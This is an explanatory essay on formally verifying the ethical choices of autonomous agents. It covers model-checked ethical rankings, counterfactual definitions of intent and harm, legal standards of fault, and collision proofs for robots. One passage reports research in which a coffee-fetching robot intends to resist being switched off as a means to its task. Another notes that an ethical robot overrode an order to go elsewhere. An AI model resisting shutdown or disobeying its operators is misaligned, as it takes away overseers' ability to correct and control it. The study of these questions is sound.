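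Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine so that AJPF could check it. The engine scores the severity of each action's predicted outcomes, such as a collision or a fall into the hole. It keeps the actions with the lowest total score for humans, then narrows those to the ones with the lowest total for the robot. The robot takes the remaining action that brings it closest to its destination.

The environment model was a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans started along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. AJPF verified that the robot always reaches its destination, but it could not verify that the humans never fall in, because sometimes the hole lies between the robot and the person it needs to reach. AJPF did verify, as Dennis later summarised it, that if the robot can always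 find a safe path to a human it believes is in danger, that human does not fall in.

Dennis and colleagues then exported the model to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which calculated that the first human never falls into the hole and that the second falls in with probability 0.71875. The difference comes from the robot's first move. The robot cannot tell that the humans are in danger until they move, so it starts by going to the safe square nearest its destination in the far corner. From there, the hole blocks its way to the second human. The engine looks only one action ahead, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect when an action will leave the robot with only unethical options.

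AJPF also checked the engine without the grid, giving it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, for a total of 65,536 cases. Whenever the engine selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole, it predicted the same for the other three. This is the same kind of result as for the aircraft, and it is compatible with the second human falling into the hole about 72% of the time.

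The probabilities differ greatly from those in the physical experiments, mainly because the grid is so crude. Bremner and colleagues concluded that it is hard to extract an accurate model of ethical reasoning when that reasoning is tightly embedded in a larger program. They built a new system with a separate ethical component, from which software extracts the model automatically. If every action the robot is considering would leave a human too close to danger, a planner suggests places where the robot could intervene. In a demonstration with two humanoid robots, one playing the human, the ethical robot intercepted the other on its way to a dangerous object. It did so even after being ordered to go somewhere else.

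The 2015 paper reports no state counts or running times, but Bremner and colleagues published theirs. They checked three formulas based on Asimov's laws, which they used only as a familiar test case:

| Options compared | States | Time per formula |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three, with added assumptions | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Without the added assumptions, Bremner and colleagues abandoned the check on three options after a week. Another check, that the robot always chooses something, quickly produced a counterexample. AJPF had supplied circular comparisons, with the first option better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first. No option was best, so the component chose nothing. The researchers therefore assumed that comparisons are never circular, and argued informally that real ones would not be.

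### Who checks the ranking?

None of these proofs shows that the ranking is right. Dennis and colleagues state that their agent autonomously chooses its actions but not its ethical policy, which people supply. *Formal Raising* (2026), which proposes ethical checks throughout an AI system's development, likewise says their result shows that an agent selects the most ethical plan "according to a specified policy".

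Apparently by mistake, the 2013 paper's program listing for the brake failure numbers the concerns in reverse, from 4 for damage to the unmanned aircraft down to 1 for a collision with the manned one. Under the published ordering rule, an agent with that list would continue straight towards the manned aircraft and still be choosing the most ethical plan according to its policy.

Dennis and Fisher argue that it is not enough for the people affected to read the ranking and approve it. Their example is a smart home they had worked on, which followed the principle of double effect. This doctrine from Catholic theology forbids, among other conditions, using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The programmers gave "people are safe" a value of 10 and "lights are on" a value of −1, because lighting uses energy. When there was a fire at night, people needed the lights to find their way out.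 Turning on the lights would have been using a bad consequence as the means to a good one, so the home did not evacuate them.

Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved those values without noticing the problem. They recommend checking specific scenarios as well as the reasoning mechanism, for example by requiring that the home always evacuates people in a fire, whatever the time of day. Such a check can expose a bad ranking only if someone thinks of the scenario and already knows the right answer.

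### Forecasts, numbers and likelihoods

The agent's choice also depends on its forecasts. If the planner had not noticed the person to the right of the runway, the agent would turn right, because doing so would appear to risk only the aircraft. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) proposes assigning forecasting to separate components, one for each ethical issue, such as safety or privacy. Engineers could then verify the choice separately from the accuracy of the forecasts.

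Even with perfect forecasts, the aircraft's ranking is based only on whether a plan risks violating a concern, not on how badly or how probably. A field with one person in it counts the same as a field with a hundred, and a remote chance of hitting someone outweighs the certain destruction of the aircraft. The 2015 engine adds up harm to several humans, but it always ranks harm to humans above harm to the robot. Dennis and colleagues point out that it may sometimes be acceptable for a robot to move slightly too close to a person to avoid being destroyed, but their engine cannot express this.

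In the 2018 paper, Dennis and Fisher list severity, uncertainty and the number of people affected among the things forecasts could include. They also concede that, without an agreed theory of morality, this type of reasoning can at best choose correctly most of the time.

Later work makes the ranking more flexible. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) sorts values into priority levels, with any number of values at each level, and defines both a qualitative and a quantitative way to compare plans. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), Kolker, Dennis and colleagues add probabilities by adapting a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which one imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. For example, someone offered either an apple or a coin toss that could win a holiday can defend choosing the toss even if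 they lose, whereas if they chose the apple they would have to justify passing up a good chance of something far better.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends this to sequences of actions and allows moral theories to share a rank. Its example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from a neighbour, Carla. If Hal waits two hours for a delivery, he has a 16% chance of surviving. If he steals the insulin, the probabilities are 60% that both live, 15% that only Hal dies, 15% that only Carla dies, and 10% that both die. If each death counts as −10, stealing has an expected value of −5 and waiting has an expected value of −8.4.

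If the duty not to steal ranked strictly first, Hal would wait regardless of these numbers. If that duty ties with the aim of minimising deaths, the planner counts objections based on either one. It looks for the course of action least likely to end in an outcome where Hal could foreseeably have done better by one of the two standards. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of moral theories to owners, regulators and the people affected.

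## Does the proof rule out harmful intent?

The philosopher Michael Bratman compared two wartime pilots who drop the same bombs and kill the same children. Terror Bomber means to kill the children to frighten the enemy into surrendering. Strategic Bomber means to destroy a munitions factory and knows the blast will also kill the children in the school next door. Bratman held that both pilots expect the deaths but only Terror Bomber intends them. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* traces the pair to Elizabeth Anscombe's discussion of terror bombing in the Second World War and to similar cases by Jonathan Bennett.

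For Bratman, the pilots differ in how they plan. Terror Bomber has to work out how to ensure the children die. If he learns that a troop movement would lead the town to evacuate the school, he has a reason not to order it, whereas Strategic Bomber can order it and carry on. If the children move, Terror Bomber has to change his target.

The rule against knowingly choosing harm, B(*φ* ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ □¬I*φ*, forbids intending either raid, because both pilots believe that a successful raid will kill children.

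In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci objects that the thought experiment leaves too much unspecified, including what goes on in the pilots' minds and whether their surroundings are identical. An engineer can at least read a BDI agent's stored goals and plans.

The logic behind BDI agents also separates aims from side effects. Rao and Georgeff did not want an agent to count as intending everything it believes will follow from what it intends. In the usual example, a patient who intends to have a tooth filled, and is sure that it will hurt, does not intend the pain. According to *Verifying autonomous systems*, the approach gives belief and intention separate logics. An agent then intends whatever follows from its intentions by logic alone, but not what follows only with the help of its beliefs.

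The model checker AJPF defines intention even more narrowly, because its operator I covers only stored goals for which the agent has chosen a plan. If a programmer writes "drop bombs on the school" as an action inside a plan rather than as a goal, AJPF will never report that the agent intends it. A proof that the agent never has a goal called "harm" would therefore show very little. The rule is useful because it also covers what the agent believes its goals will lead to.

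### A test for what an agent intends

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention using a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had something been different. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would not have taken that action had the action made no difference to the outcome. Applying this definition does not require finding a stored goal.

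They assume that the agent assigns a probability to each way the world might work and a utility, a number measuring how much it values the result, to each way things might turn out. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Let *O* be one or more outcome variables, such as whether a parcel arrives on time. The agent intends to affect *O* by doing *a* if *O* belongs to some set of variables *O′* for which

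EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a′*, with *O′* fixed at the values *a* would give it)

and no smaller part of *O′* also satisfies the inequality. EU is expected utility, and the maximum is over a chosen "reference set" of alternative actions *a′*. In words, if the agent could get the *O′* part of the result for free, some alternative would be at least as good as *a*.

The agent intends a particular value of *O*, such as "on time", if it also considers that value a possible result of *a* and no other value it considers possible has a higher expected utility.

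The definition of intent uses sets of outcomes because an agent can act for several reasons at once. In one example, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and each death is worth 50 to him. Leaving aside the risk of prison, planting the bomb is worth 100. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 50, so Louis would still plant it. Doing nothing is as good only if both would die anyway, so under the definition he intends both deaths.

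### A delivery robot in a doorway

Suppose a delivery robot gains 10 points for arriving on time and loses 3 for knocking someone over. A person is standing in a doorway. If the robot pushes through, it arrives on time but the person falls, for a total of 7. If it waits, nobody falls but it arrives late, for a total of 0. The robot pushes through because that scores higher.

To find out what it intends, fix each outcome in turn at the value that pushing would produce, and see what waiting would then be worth:

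| Fixed as if the robot had pushed | Value of waiting | At least 7? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The person falls | −3 | No |
| The robot is on time | 10 | Yes |
| Both | 7 | Yes, but punctuality alone is enough |

Under this definition, the robot intends only to arrive on time. The fall is a side effect that lowers the robot's score, which would be 10 if the person stayed upright.

The verified rule still forbids the push, as long as the program treats pushing through as something the agent intends and "person falls" as bad. The robot believes that pushing through will make the person fall, and the rule does not depend on why the robot wants to get through.

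The rule also includes the simpler ban on intended harm. If *φ* is "bad" itself, the first half of the formula becomes the agent's belief that if something bad happens, then something bad happens now or later. This is true by logic alone, so the rule forbids the agent from ever intending "bad", even when it has little hope of success.

As with the aircraft whose brakes failed, this strictness has a drawback. A robot dentist could not pull a tooth if its programmer had classed pain as bad. A rescue robot could not throw a child from a burning house, even if the fall would only injure the child and the fire would kill them.

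### How the verdict depends on the model

In the example so far, the push causes the fall and separately makes the robot punctual. Suppose instead that the person is blocking the doorway and the robot can get through only once they are on the floor. If the fall were guaranteed whatever the robot did, the robot would now be punctual even if it waited, so waiting would be worth 10 − 3 = 7, as much as pushing. The robot therefore intends the fall as well.

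We can now add a variable for the moment of contact, which both clears the doorway and causes the fall. Fixing the contact makes waiting worth 7, but fixing only the fall makes it worth −3. In this model, the robot intends to hit the person but not to knock them over.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same in a version of the trolley problem where hitting a man on a side track stops the trolley before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, whoever pulls the lever intends only the collision, but if one variable covers both, that person intends the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest using a single variable when the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. That is reasonable for a person, but a robot's developer chooses the variables and has an interest in showing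 that the robot doesn't intend harm.

Which results count as intended also depends on the reference set, the alternatives an action is compared with. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay.

### Blame without intention

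An agent can be to blame for harm it did not intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner begin with how much more likely the harm was under the chosen action *a* than under an alternative *a′*:

*δ* = max(0, Pr(harm if *a*) − Pr(harm if *a′*))

They then make an allowance for what the alternative would have cost the agent, because we do not usually blame someone for refusing to die to save another person:

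degree of blameworthiness = *δ* × (*N* − max(*c*(*a′*) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*

Here *c* is the cost of an action, and *N* is a number larger than any cost. The larger *N* is, the less cost reduces blame. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across all alternatives.

For the delivery robot, *δ* is 1, because pushing makes the fall certain and waiting prevents it. If we count lateness as a cost of 10 and set *N* to 20, the robot's blameworthiness for the fall is 0.5. With *N* at 100, it is 0.9. The definition does not set *N*, so someone has to decide how much avoiding a late delivery should reduce the robot's blame for the injury.

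### Foreseen harm in the law

Under criminal law, people are often liable for harm they foresaw, even if it was only a side effect of what they wanted. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of someone who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. The bomber doesn't want to kill the passengers but knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and in English law it can be enough for murder.

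Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applied Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to the bomber, and concluded that the bomber intends to collect the insurance but not to kill anyone. (Ashton's restatement of the definition compares *O′* only with smaller sets that still contain *O*. Read literally, that would make the deaths intended after all, and the fall in the doorway too. The original compares *O′* with every smaller set.)

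Ashton therefore adds a definition of oblique intent. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if the probability of that effect is above some high threshold, either given the action or given that the action achieves its aim. The second condition covers a bomb with only a 1.5% chance of exploding, because the passengers will probably live but will die if the bomber achieves his aim.

Whether the verified rule covers the unreliable bomb depends on how the programmer divides the plan into goals. If "the plane explodes" is a goal, the agent believes that achieving it will kill people, so the rule forbids it. If the only goal is "the bomb is on board", the agent believes only that people may die, so the rule permits it.

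Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, drew up a wider set of definitions from case law, so that what a developer calls intent has some chance of matching what a court would. Three features of the law bear on the rule:

- **The means count as intended.** In a 1960 English case, a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official.
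- **Success is irrelevant.** Someone who plants a fake bomb, believing that it is real, still has the intent. The verified rule agrees, since it depends on the agent's beliefs. A robot that set out to run over a mannequin it took for a person would violate it.
- **Plans for the future count.** Ashton defines "ulterior" intent as a commitment to act in a certain way should some situation arise. A program with fixed plans has many such commitments. AJPF's operator I does not register them in advance, but the search tries the runs where the situation does arise.

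Ashton's definition of direct intent, the kind where the result is the aim, seems too broad to me. It covers any result the agent could foresee causing, if another available action was less likely to cause it. Ashton defends this by saying that courts infer aims from conduct in this way. But waiting was less likely to hurt the person in the doorway, so by this definition the robot directly intended the fall. That removes the distinction between direct and oblique intent, which the rest of the paper maintains.

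### Intended steps along the way

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) corrects two faults in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intent. Its example is an algorithm that recommends videos and scores well whenever the user keeps watching. The algorithm scores best when the user falls asleep with the app running, though it cannot make this happen. The earlier definition counts only the best possible outcome as intended, so it implies that the algorithm intends the user to fall asleep and does not intend the ordinary watching that its recommendations cause.

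Ward and colleagues instead ask whether another action would be just as good if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. They apply this test separately to the different circumstances the agent might face. By this test, the algorithm intends the user to watch only in circumstances where its recommendation makes a difference. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome according to the agent's own model of the world.

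Their definition also covers instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only as a means to something else. To fetch coffee, the robot in their example must get the beans, work the machine and resist any attempt to switch it off before it has finished. It intends all three, because it could skip any step whose result was guaranteed anyway. It can intend to avoid being switched off even if nobody listed that as a goal. The verified rule would not prohibit this resistance unless the programmer had classed it, or something it leads to, as bad.

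Engineers can partly check for such intentions by drawing a diagram of what influences what. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through the outcome, to something it values. If such a path exists, whether the agent intends the outcome depends on the numbers. A path runs from the delivery robot's decision through the fall to its score, since the fall lowers its score by 3, yet with these numbers the robot does not intend the fall.

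### Harm that is only likely

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law written by the American Law Institute, distinguishes four levels of fault. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five US states whose provisions on fault the Code has influenced. Pennsylvania, for example, has the same four levels but calls the first "intentionally".

| Level of fault | The Code's test for a harmful result | The verified rule |
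|---|---|---|
| Purposely | Causing the result is the person's "conscious object" | Forbids it, if the harm is a stored goal or the agent believes that a goal will lead to it |
| Knowingly | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Forbids it, if the program records practical certainty as belief |
| Recklessly | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Permits it |
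| Negligently | The person should have been aware of such a risk | Permits it |

The rule applies only when the agent believes that harm will follow. Suppose the person in the doorway has a 30% chance of falling. Pushing through is now worth 10 − 0.3 × 3 = 9.1, so the robot has even more reason to do it. The rule allows the push because the robot believes only that the person might fall.

Ashton points out that an automated system may take a tiny risk so often that harm becomes likely. If each delivery has a 0.5% chance of injuring someone, the robot doesn't believe during any one delivery that it is about to hurt anyone, but the chance of at least one injury in 1,000 deliveries is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

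An engineer can verify a stricter requirement, and the cruise control had one: it accelerates only if it believes that doing so is safe. Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of `Mens Rea'*, shows how this differs from the rule against knowing harm. *Mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", is the mental part of a crime, and "stit" is short for "seeing to it that". Broersen writes each level of fault as a different duty. Where the duty is to avoid harm, an agent breaches it in these cases:

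- **Knowingly:** it knowingly sees to it that harm occurs.
- **Recklessly:** it does not knowingly see to it that harm is avoided.
- **Strict liability:** it does not see to it that harm is avoided, whatever it knows.

The rule against knowingly causing harm resembles the first duty, and the cruise control's requirement the second. A delivery robot that had to believe the doorway was safe before pushing through would wait even if the risk of harm were only 30%.

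The match is imperfect because Broersen's logic models knowledge, and an agent can only know what is true, while the cruise control's beliefs can be false. Broersen also leaves out purpose, and groups negligence with strict liability because neither depends on what the agent knew. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) later added operators for belief and intention.

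### Carelessly formed beliefs

Even the stricter requirement cannot detect negligence, because it depends on what the agent actually believes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a driver who has had several beers and thinks an accident is unlikely, and a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warning about patients with heart conditions. Neither expects to cause harm, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would calculate blame from the probabilities that the driver and the doctor should have had.

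A proof about an agent's beliefs does not cover which beliefs the agent should have had. A robot with a dirty camera may wrongly believe that a doorway is empty, push through, and still satisfy every requirement discussed so far. Fisher and colleagues would call this agent "innocent" because its beliefs were merely inaccurate. A court might call it innocent only if its owner had cleaned the camera.

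Courts have also sometimes treated wilful blindness, or deliberately avoiding finding out a fact, as equivalent to knowledge. Under the *Model Penal Code*, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false. For a verified agent, the danger of wilful blindness lies mostly in the design, because leaving out a sensor that detects people makes it easier to prove that the agent never knowingly harms anyone.

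### What the names mean

All of this assumes that the names of the entries in the agent's memory describe them accurately. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", the habit of naming part of a program after the mental ability it is supposed to have. A programmer who calls a procedure "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it something like "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it did.

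The proofs would still hold if we replaced "bad" with "G0034" throughout the satellite program and its specification, because AJPF would explore the same states and return the same answer. AJPF proved that a certain entry never appears in the satellite's memory. The claim that the satellite never believes something bad is happening depends on how people interpret that entry.

Ward and colleagues note that BDI frameworks usually take intention as a starting point instead of defining it in other terms, and are hard to combine with machine learning. They also cite Murray Shanahan's warning against casually applying words such as "believes" and "intends" to AI systems. They therefore define intention in a way that observers can test by changing an agent's situation and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

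Functionalists, who define mental states by the roles they play, can reply to McDermott that a state is an intention because of what causes it and what it does, regardless of its name or what it is made of. In line with Bratman's account of planning, a BDI agent's intention persists while the agent acts on it and leads the agent to select plans and adopt further goals. Someone studying the program could discover this even if the programmer had called the intention "G0034".

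Ashton likewise argues that intent does not require a human mind. The law already convicts companies of crimes that require intent, and New Caledonian crows bend wire into hooks to get food. Ashton also reports that the legal scholars Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor think a program with beliefs, desires and intentions could have the mental state that a crime requires.

I find the functionalist reply fairly convincing for "intention" and much less so for "bad". An entry plays the role of an intention mainly through its effects inside the program, and a model checker can examine those. But an entry means that a person is in danger only if it appears when people are in danger, and that depends on cameras, thresholds and whoever chose them. This connection can fail, as it did for the nuclear inspection robot, whose belief "stopped" did not depend on the wheels. To answer McDermott, an engineer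 therefore has to test the sensors as well as verify the program.

### Where intent changes liability

If the names are apt, a proof about intentions is most useful where the law makes intent matter. Intent can make the difference between murder and manslaughter, and it is part of the definition of some financial offences, such as spoofing, in which a trader tries to mislead the market by placing orders they intend to cancel. In private law, deceit requires intent, and a court may award extra damages for deliberate harm. Courts usually have to infer intent. Ashton quotes a trial judge who told a jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look inside. AJPF can, roughly speaking, look inside an agent to check its intentions.

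The law does not currently treat an autonomous system as a defendant, so a court is more likely to ask what its makers or owners intended. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a case in Singapore, a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the going rate. The exchange cancelled the deals, arguing that the other side must have known such a price was a mistake. The programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the court considered what the programmer had known when writing the software, months before the trades. The court was not satisfied that the programmer had known the price could only ever be accepted by mistake, so the exchange lost.

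A BDI agent with hand-written plans is similar enough that a court might reason the same way. Its developer could then offer a completed proof as evidence that they did not build the agent to do harm. A counterexample that the developer saw and ignored would be evidence that they did.

Much of the law on accidents does not require intent. Private claims usually require only negligence, and the *Model Penal Code* allows legislatures to create absolute liability offences, which apply regardless of the offender's state of mind. Under the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If the delivery robot were defective and injured someone, proof that it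 never knowingly chose harm would not by itself defeat the claim.

The American legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would extend this approach. In a 2024 essay, they describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and worry that laws requiring intent could let people escape liability by using a program instead of a person. They propose objective standards, which either attribute an intention to the program based on its conduct or require the people who use it to take reasonable care. Under these standards, a court would compare the push through the doorway with what a careful human courier would have done. The robot's stored beliefs might help explain the accident, but the court would not judge the push by them.

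## Can it be proved that no harm will occur?

An objective standard lets people judge a robot's conduct fairly afterwards, but the person in the doorway may also want a guarantee that the robot will not hurt them. This is an outcome guarantee, so it needs a model of the physical world, which Fisher and colleagues avoided by verifying choices instead. It also needs a definition of harm that a computer can check.

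### Harm is a comparison

A bad outcome is not always a harm. Patients sometimes die despite good treatment, and then we do not say that the doctor harmed them. The obvious formula for "no harm", □¬bad, misses this distinction. It means that no state on a list of forbidden states ever occurs, and for a medical program that list would surely include the patient's death.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give the example of a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Out of 100 patients, on average:

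| | Recover | Die | Die, but would have recovered untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 20 | 10 |

The probability of death is 20% with either treatment. Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, but treatment 2 kills ten people who would have recovered if left alone. Neither treatment satisfies a requirement that the patient never die, and a limit on the probability of death cannot distinguish them.

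What separates them is a comparison between what happened to a patient and what would have happened to the same patient under another action. No trial can measure this directly, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same person. It has to come from a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on others. Richens and colleagues define the harm done by an action as

harm = E[max(0, *U*(outcome of the default action) − *U*(actual outcome))]

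Here *U* measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. *E* averages over the outcomes the default action might have led to, given what is known about the actual case. The "max" means that only cases where the person would have been better off under the default action count as harm.

Someone has to choose the default action. For a drug, the default is usually no treatment. But if clinical guidelines call for treatment 1 and a doctor withholds it, the natural default is treatment 1, so the doctor may have harmed the patient by doing nothing. For a passing stranger with no duty to the patient, the default is doing nothing, so a stranger who does nothing fails to help but does no harm. Whether a robot can harm people through inaction, as Asimov's first law assumes, also depends on which default is chosen.

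### Why a penalty for bad outcomes is not enough

Richens and colleagues prove that the expected utility an action gains over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. For a program that maximises expected utility, any amount of extra harm is therefore offset by an equal amount of extra benefit, so it ranks the two treatments equally. To make the program avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from its utility, where λ sets the size of the penalty. Any λ above zero makes treatment 1 the better choice.

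Avoiding harm in this sense differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to manage her investment. The assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever Alice would have earned. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, the most it can, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variation in the return never makes the trade, and may cancel the investment, because it treats losses from the market as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm either makes the trade or scales the investment up, depending on λ.

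A programmer could try to avoid counterfactuals, for instance by adding an extra penalty for deaths after treatment 2, but this works only as long as treatment 2 is the one that kills people. If the disease changed so that the treatments swapped effects, the same penalty would steer the program towards treatment 1, which would then be the lethal one.

Richens and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which following the objective leads to a needlessly harmful action. An action is needlessly harmful if another action does less harm and is at least as good for the person on average. Retraining the program after the change does not help if the objective stays the same. The theorem requires only that the person cares to some degree about the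 outcome and not just about which action the program takes. It does not show that such a change is likely.

They also applied their definition to real data on aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia, using a statistical model fitted to the results of randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average effect on symptoms was 19.3 mg a day. With λ set to 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the curve, small gains in effect came with large increases in expected harm. A dose somewhat below 19.3 mg cut the expected harm by 90% and the effect by only 2%. These figures come from the model, and the work did not include testing the lower dose on patients.

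### When something else would have done the damage

Suppose a military drone bombs a camp that it cannot clearly identify, and the camp turns out to hold refugees. A rebel group nearby was about to attack and would have killed all of them. If harm is judged simply by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the bombing, the drone did not harm the refugees, yet it seems obvious that it did.

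The example comes from Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. (Halpern also co-wrote the test for intention that cleared the delivery robot of intending the fall.) Their definition has no default action. It uses a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if both of these conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for them than the default utility.
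2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

To test whether an action "caused" an outcome in the technical sense used here, we change the action and see whether the outcome changes, but we may hold other facts as they actually were. In reality the rebels killed nobody, because the drone killed the refugees first. If we hold fixed that the rebels killed nobody and remove the bombing, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths. Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict in similar cases by counting only some of the causal paths from an action to the outcome. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the model's builder too much freedom to pick the paths that produce the verdict they want.

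The two accounts disagree about a case that Richens and colleagues devised. A soldier is drowning, and an officer could swim out to save him. Two enemy snipers are watching. One will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier.

Compared with a rescue attempt, the officer's choice did no harm, because the first sniper would have killed the soldier. But the causal definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the first sniper never fired. With that fixed, if the officer had swum out, the second sniper would not have fired either, and the soldier would have lived. So by this definition the officer harmed the soldier, if the default is for the soldier to survive. Richens and colleagues consider this a false alarm, and it is hard to disagree. But holding facts fixed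 also gives the right answer about the drone.

Under such definitions, whether a self-driving car caused harm can depend on the default and the alternatives we include in the model. Suppose a car detects a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead. Its manufacturer allows drivers ten seconds to take control, so the car does not alert its driver, Bob, and steers into the safety fence. Bob is injured, but less badly than if the car had hit the vehicle. Beckers and colleagues conclude that the car harmed Bob, if the default is that he is uninjured. They also define strict harm, which further requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse. If the only alternative was to carry on, the car did not strictly harm Bob. Bob says that he could have swerved around the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If we add that option to the model and believe him, the car did strictly harm him.

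Anyone who wants to prove that a machine will do no harm must first choose a causal model, a default and a list of alternatives. Beckers and colleagues note that checking their definition of harm is intractable in general, though they expect the models that matter in practice to be small. Richens and colleagues point out that this definition cannot handle their drug example, where the dose can take any value in a range.

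### Proving that a robot will not collide

The strongest outcome proofs for moving machines replace harm with collision, which is much easier to define. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, still had to decide which collisions count against the robot. No controller can prevent every collision, because someone can always run into a robot that has stopped in a corner. They proved four grades of safety:

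| Grade | What the robot guarantees | What the proof assumes about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static | It never hits an obstacle | They never move |
| Passive | It never touches an obstacle while it is moving | They never exceed a known top speed |
| Passive friendly | As above, and it stops only where obstacles have room to avoid it | As above, plus a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time |
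| Passive orientation | It never touches an obstacle while moving, unless the obstacle came from outside its field of view and the robot could have stopped within the area it saw | They never exceed a known top speed |

Passive safety allows a robot to drive into the path of a forklift truck, stop, and let the truck hit it. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave the truck enough room to stop. If the truck has that room and still hits the robot, whoever controls the truck is to blame. This brings in a small part of the counterfactual idea of harm, because the proof has to cover what the truck could have done as well as what the robot did.

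A model checker such as AJPF works through a finite number of states, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously. Mitsch and colleagues therefore used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine step-by-step decisions with continuous motion. In each pass through their model's loop, the robot's controller chooses to brake, to stay still if it has already stopped, or to accelerate along a new curve if a distance test allows it. The robot and the obstacle then move according to differential equations for up to ε seconds. The proof shows that a condition that is true at the start stays true after every pass through the loop. For passive safety, this condition is that a moving robot has enough room to stop.

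The distance test for passive safety is

distance > *v*²/2*b* + *Vv*/*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *ε*(*v* + *V*))

where *v* is the robot's speed, *b* its braking, *A* its maximum acceleration and *V* the obstacles' top speed. The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far an obstacle can travel while the robot brakes. The third allows for the delay before the controller can react, during which the robot may be speeding up.

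Take a robot moving at 1 m/s that can accelerate and brake at 1 m/s² and reacts within 0.05 seconds. Among stationary obstacles (*V* = 0), it needs 0.60 m. If obstacles can move at 1 m/s, it needs 1.70 m. For friendly safety, with obstacles that react within half a second and brake at 1 m/s², it needs 2.70 m. (The paper's own list of example distances for moving obstacles repeats the figures for stationary ones, apparently by mistake.)

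The proofs cover every value of these quantities, so nobody has to redo them for a robot with better brakes. Mitsch and colleagues also proved versions that allow for errors in the measured position and speed, and for brakes that respond imperfectly, though each allowance increases the distance.

A robot that never moves satisfies all four grades. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved separately that their robot can reach a waypoint and cross an intersection. The second proof assumes that any obstacle crossing the robot's path keeps moving at some minimum speed, because otherwise the obstacle could block the intersection forever.

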